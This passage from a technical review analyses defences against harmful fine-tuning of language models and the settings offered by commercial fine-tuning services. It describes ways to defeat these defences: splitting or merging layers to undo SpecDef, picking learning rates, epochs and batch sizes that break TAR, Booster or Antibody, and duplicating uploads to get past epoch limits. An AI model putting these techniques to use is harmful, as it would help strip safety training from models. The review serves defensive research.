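The second assumption excludes the most likely way for a plateau to fail. In a bowl, with the learning rate below 2/σmax, the gradient cannot grow from one step to the next. A harmful gradient that starts small would stay small for the entire run, and so would S. A plateau can end in a steep descent only if the curvature is negative somewhere along the way, which the theorem rules out. BECON's training acts on the gradient at and near the released weights, but a long or fast attack encounters the later gradients in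 S. The theorem shows which quantities matter for the speed of an attack, but it gives no reason to expect that they will stay favourable.

### The limit on spectral defences

Nguyen and colleagues cite the 2026 paper by Rosati and colleagues for a limit on defences that rely purely on curvature. Rosati and colleagues ask what a provider could achieve by controlling only the speed of training. In their analysis, the number of training steps depends on the distance to a solution and on the largest curvature. The distance is hard to increase, because a pretrained model already lies close to good weights for most tasks. Bad minima that could trap the attacker are also rare and hard to find, which leaves curvature as the remaining option.

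Their method, SpecDef, raises the curvature directly. The singular values of a weight matrix are the factors by which it stretches its inputs in different directions. SpecDef scales up the largest singular values in a few layers and inserts an extra layer next to each of those layers to compensate, so the model's answers hardly change. But a small update to the weights now has a much larger effect.

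Rosati and colleagues tested SpecDef by applying a multiplier of 10,000 to five layers of Llama-3.1-8B and trying to retrain the model at five learning rates, from 1e-6 to 3e-5. The model broke down in every run, which they count as a successful defence. This result is better evidence than their theory, because their formulas, too, give a sufficient number of steps rather than the minimum necessary. SpecDef also blocks harmless training, which makes it useless for a fine-tuning service.

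An attacker who knows about the inflated singular values can shrink them again. The simplest way is to merge each compensating layer back into its neighbour. Rosati and colleagues prove that a more general attack works even if the provider disguises the change. The attacker replaces one layer that stretches by a factor M with k layers in a row that each stretch by the k-th root of M. For example, a factor of 1,000,000 becomes three factors of 100, and training is stable again. For a network of n layers, this adds at most (k − 1) × n layers. That number grows linearly with k, while the provider's multiplier has to grow exponentially with k to keep training unstable.

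The experiments followed this pattern. When one layer was protected and the learning rate was 3e-5, adding one layer was enough to defeat a multiplier of 100,000, adding two was enough for a million, and adding three was enough for a billion. Protecting every layer forced the attacker to enlarge the model more. A model with 360 million parameters had to grow about fourfold at a multiplier of 100,000 and about tenfold at ten million.

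If the inputs are bounded and the network's other components are reasonably smooth, only the weight matrices can raise the curvature without limit, so the theorem implies that every defence that depends on unlimited curvature, not just SpecDef, is vulnerable to the same attack. The theorem does not cover earlier defences such as RepNoise and TAR, in which Rosati and colleagues found singular values close to those of the original model. It also does not cover BECON's plateau term, even if the attack defeats BECON's curvature terms. The attack also requires adding layers, which a customer who can only upload data and enter a learning rate cannot do.

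The same operation can also weaken defences that rely on flatness. Rosati and colleagues applied a mild tenfold multiplier to 20 layers of each defended model, then retrained it on questions about dangerous biology. The RepNoise model reached 60% accuracy in 26 steps, whereas without the multiplier it had not done so in 510. Part of this speed-up was general, since an undefended model went from 100 steps to 20, but the defended model sped up far more.

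### Adam and the size of harmful gradients

BECON's theorem describes plain gradient descent, but its authors ran their attacks with AdamW. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient, and it moves the weight by

η × m / (√v + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant, usually 1e-8. Suppose a defence makes every harmful gradient ten times smaller. Then m is ten times smaller, √v is ten times smaller as well, and the weight moves exactly as far as before. This follows from the formula and needs no experiment. The cancellation is incomplete in two cases. If the gradients are so small that √v is close to ε, the steps do shrink. They also shrink if the harmful signal is weak compared with the random variation between batches, because averaging removes much of that variation from m but not from v.

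With harmful-only data, each weight moves by roughly the learning rate η per step, no matter how flat the region is. The width of the region still matters. If the slope stays gentle until each weight has moved by 0.005, a run that pushes steadily in one direction leaves the region in about 500 steps at a learning rate of 1e-5 and 50 steps at 1e-4. Making the region ten times flatter changes neither number, but it does reduce what the attacker gains on the way, because the loss now falls at each step in proportion to the gradient instead of its square.

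Adam can also move the model a long way in a few steps when many weights change at once. If 16 million adapter weights each move by 1e-5, the total distance is 0.04, and the run could leave the region of radius 0.1 in three steps instead of 10,000. The model's harmful score was still only 1.00 after five epochs of harmful-only training at 1e-5, even though this calculation, taken literally, implies that BECON gives no protection against AdamW. Either the flat region extends well past the distance used in training, or most of Adam's movement is in directions that have little effect on harmful answers. Nguyen and colleagues do not report a measurement that would show which explanation is right.

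With **mixed data**, smaller harmful gradients do help, because the harmless examples keep v large. If one example in ten in a batch is harmful and every example has a gradient of 1 for a given weight, the harmful examples contribute 0.1 to the average gradient and the harmless ones 0.9. A defence that shrinks the harmful gradients tenfold reduces their contribution to 0.01 out of 0.91, or about 1%. Adam divides the whole average by roughly the same number as before, so it does not restore the harmful part. Nguyen and colleagues use this idea in the Antibody paper, treating the harmful gradients as negligible at the beginning of fine-tuning, so that the harmless examples alone drive the update.

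That advantage can fade during the run, because the harmless gradients shrink as the model learns the customer's task, and the harmful share of each update grows. Adam also scales each weight separately, so a weight that matters little for the customer's task can still receive a large harmful update. The harmless updates move the model at Adam's usual pace and may carry it out of the flat region without any help from the attacker. A defence that shrinks harmful gradients should therefore look better at a low harmful ratio than on purely harmful data, so a good result at a low ratio is weak evidence that the defence works on purely harmful data.

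Adam also explains why a SpecDef multiplier that is too small can help the attacker. In harmful fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B at a learning rate of 1e-6, Rosati and colleagues needed 293 steps to reach their target on the original model and 33 on one with a multiplier of 1,000, although at least one of those runs damaged the model. Adam moves the weights at the same pace in both cases, but each movement has a larger effect in the model with the multiplier.

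### Steps needed at different learning rates

If each weight moves by about the learning rate η per step, then η times the number of steps should roughly indicate how far an attack has progressed. Rosati and colleagues provide data to check this. They used AdamW to retrain models on biology questions from WMDP, a test of knowledge relevant to weapons, and counted the steps until accuracy passed 60%.

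| Model | 1e-6 | 5e-6 | 8e-6 | 1e-5 | 3e-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no defence | 93 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| RepNoise | not reached in 510 | 40 | 30 | 30 | 33 |
| TAR | not reached in 510 | 126 | 76 | 66 | 66 |

For TAR, the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps needed to defeat it is nearly constant over the middle of the range: 0.00063 at 5e-6, 0.00061 at 8e-6 and 0.00066 at 1e-5. If the product were similar at 1e-6, an attack would need more than 600 steps, so a 510-step run would end just before it succeeded. An evaluation at 1e-6 alone would have made TAR look very strong, with accuracy still at 31%, even though an attack at 5e-6 defeated it in 126 steps.

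The rule fails at both ends of the range. Raising the learning rate from 1e-5 to 3e-5 did not reduce the number of steps needed against TAR or RepNoise. At 1e-6, RepNoise lasted longer than the rule predicts. Its results at the middle rates suggest 200 to 300 steps, but after 510 steps the model had reached only 47%. A region of small, noisy gradients could cause this, since Adam takes smaller steps there, but the step counts alone cannot confirm it. The comparison between the TAR model and the undefended model is also uneven, because the TAR model started at 29% accuracy and the undefended model at 48%, so the TAR model had more to relearn.

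## How protection and task accuracy change as a service changes its settings

A fine-tuning service must teach the model a customer's task, so it cannot choose its settings for safety alone. Immunization helps the service only if some settings keep the harmful score low and give good accuracy on the task. Such settings exist for sorting film reviews, but whether they exist for grade-school maths depends on the model and varies greatly between experiments.

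### The Antidote tests

In the 2024 version of the Antidote paper, Huang and colleagues called this conflict the "hyper-parameter sensitivity issue". They gave Llama2-7B either plain safety training or immunization with Vaccine or RepNoise, then fine-tuned it on a mixture of harmless and harmful examples. They varied the learning rate with the run fixed at 20 epochs, and separately varied the number of epochs with the learning rate fixed at 1e-5. The immunized models' harmful scores tended to rise as either setting increased. Lisa and LDIFS, two defences that try to keep the model close to its safety-trained state during the customer's fine-tuning, weakened in the same way.

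The rest of the paper uses heavier default settings than the later service experiments, with 5,000 examples instead of 1,000 and a learning rate of 1e-4 instead of 1e-5. Both use 20 epochs. Under the heavier settings, with SST2 as the task and a harmful ratio of 0.2, immunization made almost no difference to safety. The harmful score was 79.4 after plain safety training, 77.9 with RepNoise and 81.5 with Vaccine. All three models classified about 95% of the film reviews correctly, which would have satisfied the customer.

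Immunization helped a little when the data contained no harmful examples. After fine-tuning on clean SST2 data under the same settings, the plain model had a harmful score of 52.3, compared with 42.4 for RepNoise and 44.8 for Vaccine. When 5% of the examples were harmful, both immunized models scored slightly worse than the plain one. Immunization also didn't help with a small upload of 100 examples, 20 of them harmful, after which all three models scored about 66.

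Huang and colleagues repeated the learning-rate test on GSM8K, the grade-school maths problems, and reported accuracy next to the harmful scores:

| | 1e-7 | 1e-6 | 1e-5 | 1e-4 | 1e-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful score, plain safety training | 52.8 | 70.3 | 80.1 | 77.8 | 79.8 |
| Harmful score, RepNoise | 52.5 | 70.1 | 79.0 | 80.2 | 75.5 |
| Harmful score, Vaccine | 46.5 | 66.0 | 79.4 | 80.6 | 77.5 |
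| Accuracy (%), plain safety training | 4.3 | 14.0 | 23.1 | 21.9 | 23.3 |
| Accuracy (%), RepNoise | 4.8 | 12.6 | 24.9 | 23.5 | 24.7 |
| Accuracy (%), Vaccine | 1.8 | 10.9 | 25.5 | 24.2 | 25.8 |

The 2024 paper argues that a large learning rate is necessary for good accuracy. That is true here up to 1e-5, where accuracy reaches 23% to 25%, but raising the rate another hundredfold does not improve it. Harmful scores are already close to 80 at 1e-5, so safety and accuracy conflict well below the paper's default rate of 1e-4. No learning rate in the table gives both useful accuracy and a worthwhile benefit from immunization. Vaccine's largest advantage over plain safety training is 6.3 points, at 1e-7, where its model solves fewer than 2% of the problems.

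Customers have even less reason to ask for long runs, at least at a learning rate of 1e-4. The GSM8K test that varied the number of epochs evidently used that rate, since its scores at 20 epochs match those in the 1e-4 column above. One epoch brought the plain model to 21.0% accuracy and a harmful score of 76.5. Five epochs raised accuracy to about 26% for all three models, and training for up to 40 epochs did not meaningfully improve on that. However, immunization had already failed after one epoch.

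In the abstract of the 2025 conference version of the Antidote paper, Huang and colleagues still report that a large learning rate or many epochs "can easily invalidate the defense", but they no longer say that good performance requires such settings. The new wording fits the GSM8K results better than the original did.

The tests are also limited evidence about immunization in general. The models were not very safe to begin with. At 1e-7, where fine-tuning taught them almost no maths, they still had harmful scores of about 50, so these runs cannot show how well immunization protects a model that starts out refusing nearly everything. Huang and colleagues also replaced RepNoise's default settings because the defaults made training unstable in their set-up, and the new settings may have weakened the method.

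Low accuracy also explains some of the lower harmful scores in the same experiment. At a learning rate of 1e-5, LDIFS had a harmful score of 59.0, about 20 points below the immunized models, but it solved only 5.4% of the maths problems. Lisa scored 64.4 with 13.6% accuracy. A learning rate of 1e-3 raised Lisa's accuracy to 24.7%, but it also raised the harmful score to 77.3, about the same as Vaccine's.

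### How much training different tasks need

The Antibody experiments used the same base model but trained it more lightly, with 1,000 examples, a learning rate of 1e-5 and 20 epochs. On SST2, Nguyen and colleagues measured 92.7% accuracy after plain safety training. Huang and colleagues, also with 1,000 examples and a harmful ratio of 0.2, measured 94.7% at 1e-4. The tenfold higher learning rate came with a gain of only two points, some of which may be due to differences in batch size or adapter rank. Customers who classify film reviews would therefore lose little accuracy if a provider fixed the learning rate at 1e-5.

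The gap is larger on AGNEWS, where the model sorts news items by topic. Accuracy was 85.4% in the Antibody experiments and 92.7% in the Antidote experiments. The Antidote run used five times as many examples as well as the higher learning rate, so the seven-point difference cannot be attributed to the settings alone.

On GSM8K, accuracy was 10.9% with the lighter training and between 21% and 27% in the Antidote runs at learning rates of 1e-5 and above. More data again explains only part of the difference, because Huang and colleagues used the same 5,000 examples in every column of the table above, and accuracy rose from 14.0% at 1e-6 to 23.1% at 1e-5.

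Multiplying the learning rate by the number of steps allows a rough comparison of the two experiments. Both used α = 4, so the comparison is reasonable despite their different ranks. If the Antidote runs used a batch size of 5, as Vaccine did, each took 20,000 steps. At a learning rate of 1e-6, the product is 0.02, and the plain model solved 14.0% of the problems. The Antibody run took about 1,250 steps at 1e-5, which gives a product of 0.0125, and its accuracy was 10.9%. At 1e-5, the Antidote product is 0.2, 16 times that of the Antibody run. The lighter training therefore seems to stop well before Llama-2-7B has learned what it can from this kind of data.

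Immunization does not have to make the task harder to learn. With the lighter training, the Booster model was safer than the plain model and solved more of the GSM8K problems (16.3% versus 10.9%). Heavier training still gave higher accuracy, so a customer would have a reason to ask for it.

The newer Qwen-2-7B is a much better case for fixed settings. Under the lighter training, its Booster version solved 68.6% of the problems and had a harmful score of 2.2, while the plain version solved 64.7% and scored 14.5. A provider with this model and this task could keep the learning rate at 1e-5 and offer a product that is both safe and useful. It is less clear how much the model learned from the training, because it may already have been able to solve many of these problems. Gemma-2-9B also did fairly well with Booster, solving 59.0% of the problems, but its harmful score was 22.1, compared with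 32.1 for the plain version.

LoRA studies unrelated to safety generally find the best results at higher learning rates. *One Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) compares six rates on LLaMA-2-7B. Ordinary LoRA's average accuracy over several tasks peaks at 77.6% near 2e-4, but is only 66.2% at 5e-5 and 61.1% at 5e-4. A provider that fixed the rate at 5e-5, a quarter of the best value, would lower its customers' average accuracy by about 11 points.

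*Learning Rate Matters* reports a similar pattern for Gemma-3-1B, a small model from Google, trained on 100,000 maths examples. With a batch size of 16, accuracy was 9.8% at a learning rate of 1.1e-5 and 20.0% at 2e-4. It fell to 11.7% at 1.1e-3 and almost to zero at 2e-3. A rate that is too low or too high can therefore make a customer's model much less accurate, so providers have a commercial reason, apart from safety, to restrict the choice.

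Those adapters used α = 128, while the Antibody and Antidote adapters used α = 4. By the rule for the start of training, the same learning rate moves the model about 32 times as far with α = 128. Even with α = 128, a rate of 1.1e-5 was too low for the maths task. The conversion is rough, and the models and data differ, so the best rate in one set-up does not carry over directly to the other. But the gap between the settings in immunization experiments and those in ordinary LoRA research is probably wider than the gap between their reported learning rates.

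The best learning rate also depends on the batch size. In the same Gemma experiments, it was 2e-4 for batches of 16, 6.3e-4 for batches of 64 and 1.1e-3 for batches of 128. At a constant learning rate of 1.1e-5, accuracy fell from 9.8% to 5.7% when the batch size rose from 16 to 128, since larger batches mean fewer updates per epoch. If a provider fixes the learning rate but not the batch size, customers still have considerable influence over how much the model learns and how many harmful updates it makes.

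A higher printed rate does not always mean heavier training, either. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) uses one recipe for SST2, GSM8K and code: a peak learning rate of 5e-5, three epochs and a batch size of 5, with α = 4. Each uploaded example then accounts for 0.6 updates, compared with two in Booster's default run. Multiplied by the learning rate, this gives 3e-5 per example for the first recipe and 2e-5 for Booster's. The first recipe also has a schedule that roughly halves the total, so its overall push may be no larger than Booster's, despite a learning rate five times as high. (These are only the settings that one group chose, which is no evidence that the tasks need them.)

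Changes to LoRA itself can also make a fixed learning rate misleading. *One Rate Is Not Enough* proposes a variant that adapts the rate for each of the small components that make up the adapter. At the low end of the tested range, it beat ordinary LoRA by 13.7 points. A provider could adopt it to improve accuracy at a low fixed rate, but some components may then change much more than in ordinary LoRA. The provider would therefore have to repeat its safety tests even though the fixed rate was the same.

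### Longer and faster runs with Booster and Antibody

The Antibody experiments are a fairer test of how far protection extends than the Antidote tests because they start from much safer models. After fine-tuning on clean GSM8K data, the plain Llama-2-7B model had a harmful score of only 2.1. With a harmful ratio of 0.2, Booster was much safer than the plain model, so the experiments can show whether changing the settings weakens its protection.

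Nguyen and colleagues varied the number of epochs from 10 to 100 and, separately, raised the learning rate. Booster's harmful score increased significantly over longer runs and climbed quickly at higher learning rates. Antibody's score stayed below 10 for up to 100 epochs and began to rise significantly only when the learning rate reached 1e-4. If the learning-rate runs lasted the default 20 epochs, the product of learning rate and steps was about 0.125 at that point, compared with about 0.06 for 100 epochs at 1e-5. The longest run may therefore have ended before Antibody's protection weakened.

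Antibody's weighting is a likely reason for its wider range. The weighting also acts during the customer's fine-tuning, while the Booster models went through ordinary fine-tuning. Without the weighting, Antibody's harmful score at the default settings was 13.0, worse than Booster's 9.1. The comparison therefore does not show that Antibody immunizes models better.

Nguyen and colleagues plotted harmful scores for these runs but not accuracy, so it is unclear whether the longer and faster runs taught the model more maths. A defence that stays safe for 100 epochs is much more valuable if the extra 80 improve the customer's model. The weighting can slow useful learning as well as harmful learning. At the default settings it reduced GSM8K accuracy from 16.0% to 13.8%, though the full method brought it back up to 15.1%.

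The range also depends on the task. After 100 epochs, Antibody's harmful score was still below 10 on GSM8K's maths problems but was 24.2 on AlpacaEval's general instructions, with the same learning rate and fewer examples. On AlpacaEval, judges preferred the Antibody model's answers 58.1% of the time, compared with 61.4% for plain safety training and 65.2% for Booster. Requests for general advice resemble harmful requests more closely than maths problems do, which may make it harder for a model to learn one without the other. A provider that had tested Antibody only on maths fine-tuning would have overestimated how well it protects a general assistant.

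Tests of other immunized models also show that longer training weakens protection. In *Panacea*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) call such defences fragile because a model can still learn harmful knowledge within a few fine-tuning steps. The paper's January 2025 version reports that harmful scores rose significantly with more steps for two immunization methods, although more slowly than without a defence. This slower rise can be enough for a service that keeps its training runs short, but it helps much less when customers need long runs.

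### Patcher and full fine-tuning

Patcher is designed to protect models from longer attacks. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) tests it in the open-weight setting, where the attacker has the weights and trains all of them. The attack data still resembles a customer's upload to a fine-tuning service, with 200 harmful examples and 800 from GSM8K. The default attack makes 2,000 updates with a batch size of 4, or eight epochs, at a learning rate of 1e-5. That rate is more ordinary here than in the service experiments, because full fine-tuning usually works best at about a tenth of LoRA's learning rate.

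Older immunization methods gave no protection against this attack. The tests measured the share of harmful prompts from AdvBench, a standard collection, that Qwen2.5-1.5B answered after being attacked. The model answered 56.0% with plain safety training, 57.4% with Booster and 72.6% with Vaccine. With Patcher, it answered 18.2%.

In Patcher, the provider simulates an attack by fine-tuning a copy of the model on harmful data for 300 steps, and records how far each weight moves. As a defence, it then trains the original model to refuse harmful requests both with and without that displacement added to its weights. It repeats this cycle 15 times. The provider can reuse one displacement for up to 1,000 defence steps, which makes it practical to simulate an attack of hundreds of steps. Protection improved quickly as the simulated attack grew from 50 to 300 steps, and further increases helped less.

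The simulated attack and the default test attack share the same learning rate and batch size. The main results therefore show that Patcher can resist an attack several times longer than the one in its training, but not a faster one. The paper's theory assumes a shared learning rate η as well. It concerns the gradient that the provider would need in order to improve safety after a test attack of T_test steps, which the provider estimates from a simulated attack of T_train steps. For a small η, the relative error of this estimate is at most about

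η × [M₋ × T_test + M₊ × G × (T_test − T_train)]

M₋ and M₊ are upper bounds on the curvature of the loss on harmful and safe answers, respectively, and G bounds the size of the harmful gradient relative to the safe one. A longer simulation shrinks the second term, and a simulation as long as the attack removes it. The first term remains and grows with the learning rate times the number of attack steps. This is only an upper limit on the error, so it neither proves that Patcher fails against faster training nor assures a provider that it works.

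Patcher's protection also weakened as the fine-tuning set grew, and it depended on where the harmful examples came from. When the attack used Toxic-DPO, which the provider had not trained against, the model answered 71.4% of the AdvBench prompts, compared with 76.1% after plain safety training. A service that let customers train all the weights would therefore need its own tests with larger uploads, unfamiliar harmful data and higher learning rates, even if it capped training at 2,000 steps.

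### Careful settings without immunization

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* that poor training choices cause much of the safety loss that other researchers attribute to fine-tuning, so well-chosen settings alone could prevent much of it. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta had already trained for safety, on Dolly, a set of about 14,400 harmless instructions. The tuned model gave unsafe answers to 16.0% of harmful prompts. They reduced this to 4.6% by adjusting the learning rate, batch size, number of epochs and gradient accumulation. (Gradient accumulation adds up the gradients of several batches before each update, much like using a larger batch.) The model's score on MT-Bench, a test of instruction following, stayed about the same.

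A lower learning rate can look safe just because the model learns less, so Kim and colleagues gave the slower runs more epochs. At 5e-5, unsafe answers remained common however long the run lasted. At a lower rate, the share of unsafe answers fell from 15.6% to 8.6% while the MT-Bench score stayed at about 3.9 out of 10. This is good evidence that a provider can improve safety by choosing settings carefully, and that two runs can be equally useful to the customer but differ in how much they damage the model's refusals.

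However, the training data was harmless, and none of the models was immunized. With harmless data, the loss of refusals is a side effect that smaller or smoother updates may avoid. When the upload contains harmful answers, the training objective rewards reproducing them, so a run that fits the data well will tend to learn them. The choice of harmless data also mattered at least as much as the settings. Training on 15,000 examples from ORCA, another instruction set, produced no unsafe answers and a higher MT-Bench score than training on Dolly did. The safety measure was also fairly crude, because it counted any answer containing a listed refusal phrase as safe.

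Several GSM8K runs in the Antidote paper reached similar accuracy with different training settings, which allows a rough check of how those settings affect safety on mixed data. The plain model reached 21.0% accuracy with a harmful score of 76.5 after one epoch at a learning rate of 1e-4, 23.1% and 80.1 after twenty epochs at 1e-5, and 23.3% and 79.8 after twenty epochs at 1e-3. The lower learning rate was no safer once the model had learned the task, and the same was true with Vaccine and RepNoise. But these models were already fairly unsafe before fine-tuning, and Huang and colleagues did not vary the batch size, one of the settings that helped Kim and colleagues. A model with strong safety training and larger batches might still do better on the same data.

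## Who chooses the settings in current fine-tuning services

OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and the cloud company Nebius all run fine-tuning on their own machines but let customers choose the number of epochs and either the learning rate or a multiplier on it. Customers who change nothing get the provider's defaults, much as the immunization experiments assume, but an attacker has no reason to keep the defaults.

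### OpenAI's settings

According to OpenAI's *Create fine-tuning job*, customers can set the number of epochs, the batch size and the learning-rate multiplier, or keep the default, "auto", which lets OpenAI decide. A job can run for 1 to 50 epochs with a batch size of 1 to 256. The multiplier must be greater than zero, and OpenAI lists no maximum.

Within these limits, customers can vary the number of training steps widely. With 1,000 examples, one epoch at a batch size of 256 takes 4 steps, while 50 epochs at a batch size of 1 take 50,000. The longer run has 25 times as many steps as Booster's default run, and the customer can choose it without changing the learning rate.

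Customers had less choice for a time in 2023. On 28 August, masa_u (2023) asked on OpenAI's forum how to move an old fine-tuning command to the company's new interface. Another user answered on 5 September that the number of epochs was the only setting the new interface supported. A reply to krkothan in *Unable to configure hyper params using FineTuningJob() API* gives the same account of GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning at its launch. In the undated forum thread *Fine-tuning API hyperparameters*, someone asks why the older documentation also offered a batch size and a learning-rate multiplier, and is told that these are "now handled internally".

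The assumption that the provider fixes the settings was closest to true at OpenAI in late summer 2023. Even then, customers chose the number of epochs and the size of the upload. OpenAI later let customers choose the other two settings again. In April 2024, its *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API* announced that customers could configure the available settings from a web dashboard as well as through code.

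OpenAI offers two other training methods. In direct preference optimization, the model learns from pairs of answers, one of which the customer prefers. The customer can also set beta, a number above 0 and up to 2 that controls the penalty for moving away from a reference model. A low beta lets the model change more. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies a grader that scores the model's answers, and OpenAI's *Fine Tuning* lists further settings, such as a multiplier on the computing used for exploration. The immunization experiments on fine-tuning services used supervised training, so they did not test what happens when a customer switches to another method.

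### The end of OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning

OpenAI is closing this service in stages. On 7 May 2026, it stopped accepting jobs from organizations that had never run a fine-tuning job. On 2 July, it stopped accepting them from organizations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers will no longer be able to create jobs from 6 January 2027.

Tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models. It will retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions on 14 January 2027. A customer who tunes one of these models in the first days of that month will have it for less than two weeks, although OpenAI may sell some developers dedicated capacity to keep using a retired model.

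Any harmful models that customers made on the service will also stop working on the retirement dates, because OpenAI hosts the tuned models and can switch them off. From January, whether customers can choose their own settings will mostly depend on other providers. OpenAI's notice covers only its own self-serve platform, and Microsoft runs a separate service for tuning OpenAI's models.

### What five providers let customers set

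As of December 2025, Microsoft offered the same three settings as OpenAI and suggested multipliers between 0.02 and 0.2. Microsoft's *Create a fine-tuning job* lists "auto" as the only permitted value for all three, which would mean that Microsoft chooses them all. That listing is probably incomplete, since Bolli entered three epochs, a batch size of 1 and a multiplier of 1.0 in February 2026.

Google's customers can set the number of epochs, a learning-rate multiplier and the adapter size, according to Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*. An earlier version of that guide gives the default multiplier as 1. Google Cloud's command-line reference lists six permitted adapter sizes, from 1 to 32.

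Amazon sets different limits on fine-tuning settings for each model family on Bedrock, its model-hosting service. AWS's *Amazon Nova Understanding model customization hyperparameters* lists three settings for Nova, Amazon's own family. Barking Iguana's *Lab 12 — Fine-tune a model and read the loss curves*, a tutorial that quotes Amazon's user guide, gives their ranges as 1 to 5 epochs, a learning rate from 1e-6 to 1e-4, and up to 100 warm-up steps, during which the learning rate rises to its full value.

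The learning-rate range for Nova is less certain than the limit on epochs. AWS News' *Customize Amazon Nova models with Amazon Bedrock fine-tuning* (2026), a summary of an Amazon post from April 2026, also gives 1 to 5 epochs but lists a learning-rate multiplier instead of an absolute rate. Barking Iguana states that Nova has no such multiplier.

For Meta's Llama 3.2 models, AWS's *Meta Llama 3.2 model customization hyperparameters* allows up to 10 epochs and fixes the batch size at 1.

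Nebius gives customers the most control of the five services. They can choose between LoRA and full fine-tuning and set the adapter's rank and alpha, as well as the learning rate, epochs and batch size (*How to fine-tune your custom model*).

The table gives defaults in brackets. An empty cell is a point left unconfirmed, and the service may still offer the option.

| Service | Epochs | Batch size | Learning rate | Adapter | Further training of a tuned model | Download of tuned weights |
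|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1–50 (auto) | 1–256 (auto) | multiplier above 0, no listed maximum (auto) | | | |
| Microsoft, OpenAI models | adjustable | adjustable, maximum depends on the model | multiplier, 0.02–0.2 suggested | LoRA | yes | |
| Google | adjustable (depends on dataset size) | | multiplier (1) | size 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 | yes, for open models | |
| Amazon, Nova | 1–5 (2) | not adjustable | 1e-6 to 1e-4 (1e-5) | | | |
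| Amazon, Llama 3.2 | 1–10 (5) | fixed at 1 | adjustable | | | |
| Nebius | 1–20 (3) | adjustable (8) | 0 or more, no listed maximum (1e-5) | optional; rank 8–128 (8), alpha 8 or more (8) | | yes |

The table covers only five companies, so it cannot show how common each arrangement is across the market. It also leaves out some of these companies' products. Microsoft offers Llama 4 Scout through what it calls managed compute, where customers use their own GPU allocation, and it advertises more settings there than in its serverless service. Amazon's SageMaker lets customers set LoRA's alpha and dropout, according to AWS's *Foundation models and hyperparameters for fine-tuning*. A claim about "fine-tuning on Amazon" is too broad to test, because a customer may have three settings in one Amazon product and many more in another.

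Documentation can also list settings for a model that is no longer available. AWS's *Anthropic Claude 3 model customization hyperparameters* lists up to 10 epochs, a batch size from 4 to 256 and a learning-rate multiplier. Claude 3 Haiku reached end of life on Bedrock on 10 September 2026, according to Barking Iguana's *Exam Room · Advanced Generative AI Developer*, so customers can no longer choose it as a base model.

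### Customers who keep the defaults

Many customers may never change these settings. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* recommends leaving them all unset for the first run. A comment in the sample code of Google Cloud's *Fine-tune Gemini using custom settings for advanced use cases* likewise advises customers to rely on automatic selection.

A company might cause harm by accident, for example by uploading unfiltered customer-service logs. If it follows the standard advice, it will train with the provider's settings, so the immunization experiments are roughly right to assume that the provider fixes them. Testing an immunized model at the default settings is therefore useful. The provider would have to test more than one value, though, because OpenAI chooses its defaults according to the size of the dataset, and Google adjusts its default number of epochs in the same way.

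For later runs, OpenAI suggests adding one or two epochs if the model does not follow the training data closely enough, and raising the learning-rate multiplier if training does not seem to converge. Someone fine-tuning an immunized model on harmful data would probably see these same problems, since immunization is meant to make harmful examples hard to learn. Following OpenAI's advice would then move the settings in the direction that weakens the protection, even if the attacker did not know that the model was immunized.

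The services also make it easy to compare runs. Microsoft shows the training loss and accuracy during a job, and Nebius reports the loss at each checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from partway through the run. In 2024, OpenAI added more detailed training metrics and a way to rerun jobs from earlier configurations. These features help customers improve their models, but they also help an attacker search for settings that defeat the immunization.

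### Multipliers and absolute learning rates

OpenAI, Microsoft and Google ask for a multiplier, so the rate at which the model actually trains is

learning rate = multiplier × base rate

Published results for a defence refer to the actual learning rate, but OpenAI describes its multiplier only as a scaling factor for the learning rate. Google Cloud's *Tuning API* describes Google's multiplier as an adjustment to "the default learning rate", without giving that rate.

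If the base learning rate is 1e-5, a multiplier of 1 matches the rate used in most of the service experiments, and a multiplier of 10 gives 1e-4, where Antibody's protection began to weaken. If the base learning rate is 2e-4, a multiplier of 1 gives twenty times the rate used in most of those experiments. An outside researcher who knows only the multiplier cannot tell which case applies.

Microsoft's guide defines the fine-tuning learning rate as the pretraining rate times the multiplier. If a model's pretraining rate was 1e-4, Microsoft's suggested multipliers of 0.02 to 0.2 would give rates from 2e-6 to 2e-5, a range that includes the usual research value. However, Bolli uses a multiplier of 1.0 for GPT-4.1, five times the top of the suggested range. Under the guide's definition, this would train the model at its full pretraining rate. Either Bolli's multiplier is unusually high or the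 definition does not fit this model, and outsiders cannot find out which.

A provider that lets customers set a multiplier can still test its service properly, because it knows its own base rate. It could measure its immunized model at every multiplier it accepts, but it would have to repeat the measurements whenever it changed the base rate, because the same multiplier would then produce a different run.

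An absolute learning rate is easier to compare with published results, but it can also mislead. Nebius's default is 1e-5, the same as in the service experiments. However, LoRA is off by default at Nebius, so the rate applies to full fine-tuning, where 1e-5 is fairly ordinary. The experiments use LoRA, for which 1e-5 is low.

Nebius sets LoRA's rank and alpha to 8 by default, which gives a scaling factor of 1, eight times the factor in the Booster experiments. Customers could not reproduce Booster's adapter exactly, because it has an alpha of 4 and Nebius requires at least 8. Nebius lists no maximum for alpha. Raising it from 8 to 800 would have about the same effect at the start of training as raising the learning rate a hundredfold, so a provider that capped the learning rate but not alpha would limit customers very little.

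### Epochs and steps

A limit on epochs does not fix the number of updates, which also depends on the upload and the batch size:

steps = epochs × examples ÷ batch size

Steps and epochs are easy to confuse. Google's guide, for example, tells customers to enter "the number of steps" in the field for the number of epochs.

For Llama 3.2 on Bedrock, the batch size is always 1 and the default is five epochs. At these settings, 400 examples take 2,000 steps, the same as Booster's default run, while 10,000 examples take 50,000. Amazon sets the batch size and the default number of epochs, but the customer still decides how long the model trains by choosing how many examples to upload.

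An attacker could train for more passes without new data by copying every example ten times into the uploaded file. One epoch would then be roughly equivalent to ten on the original data, so Nova's limit of five epochs would allow about fifty passes through the original examples, unless Amazon removes duplicates or limits the upload size tightly enough.

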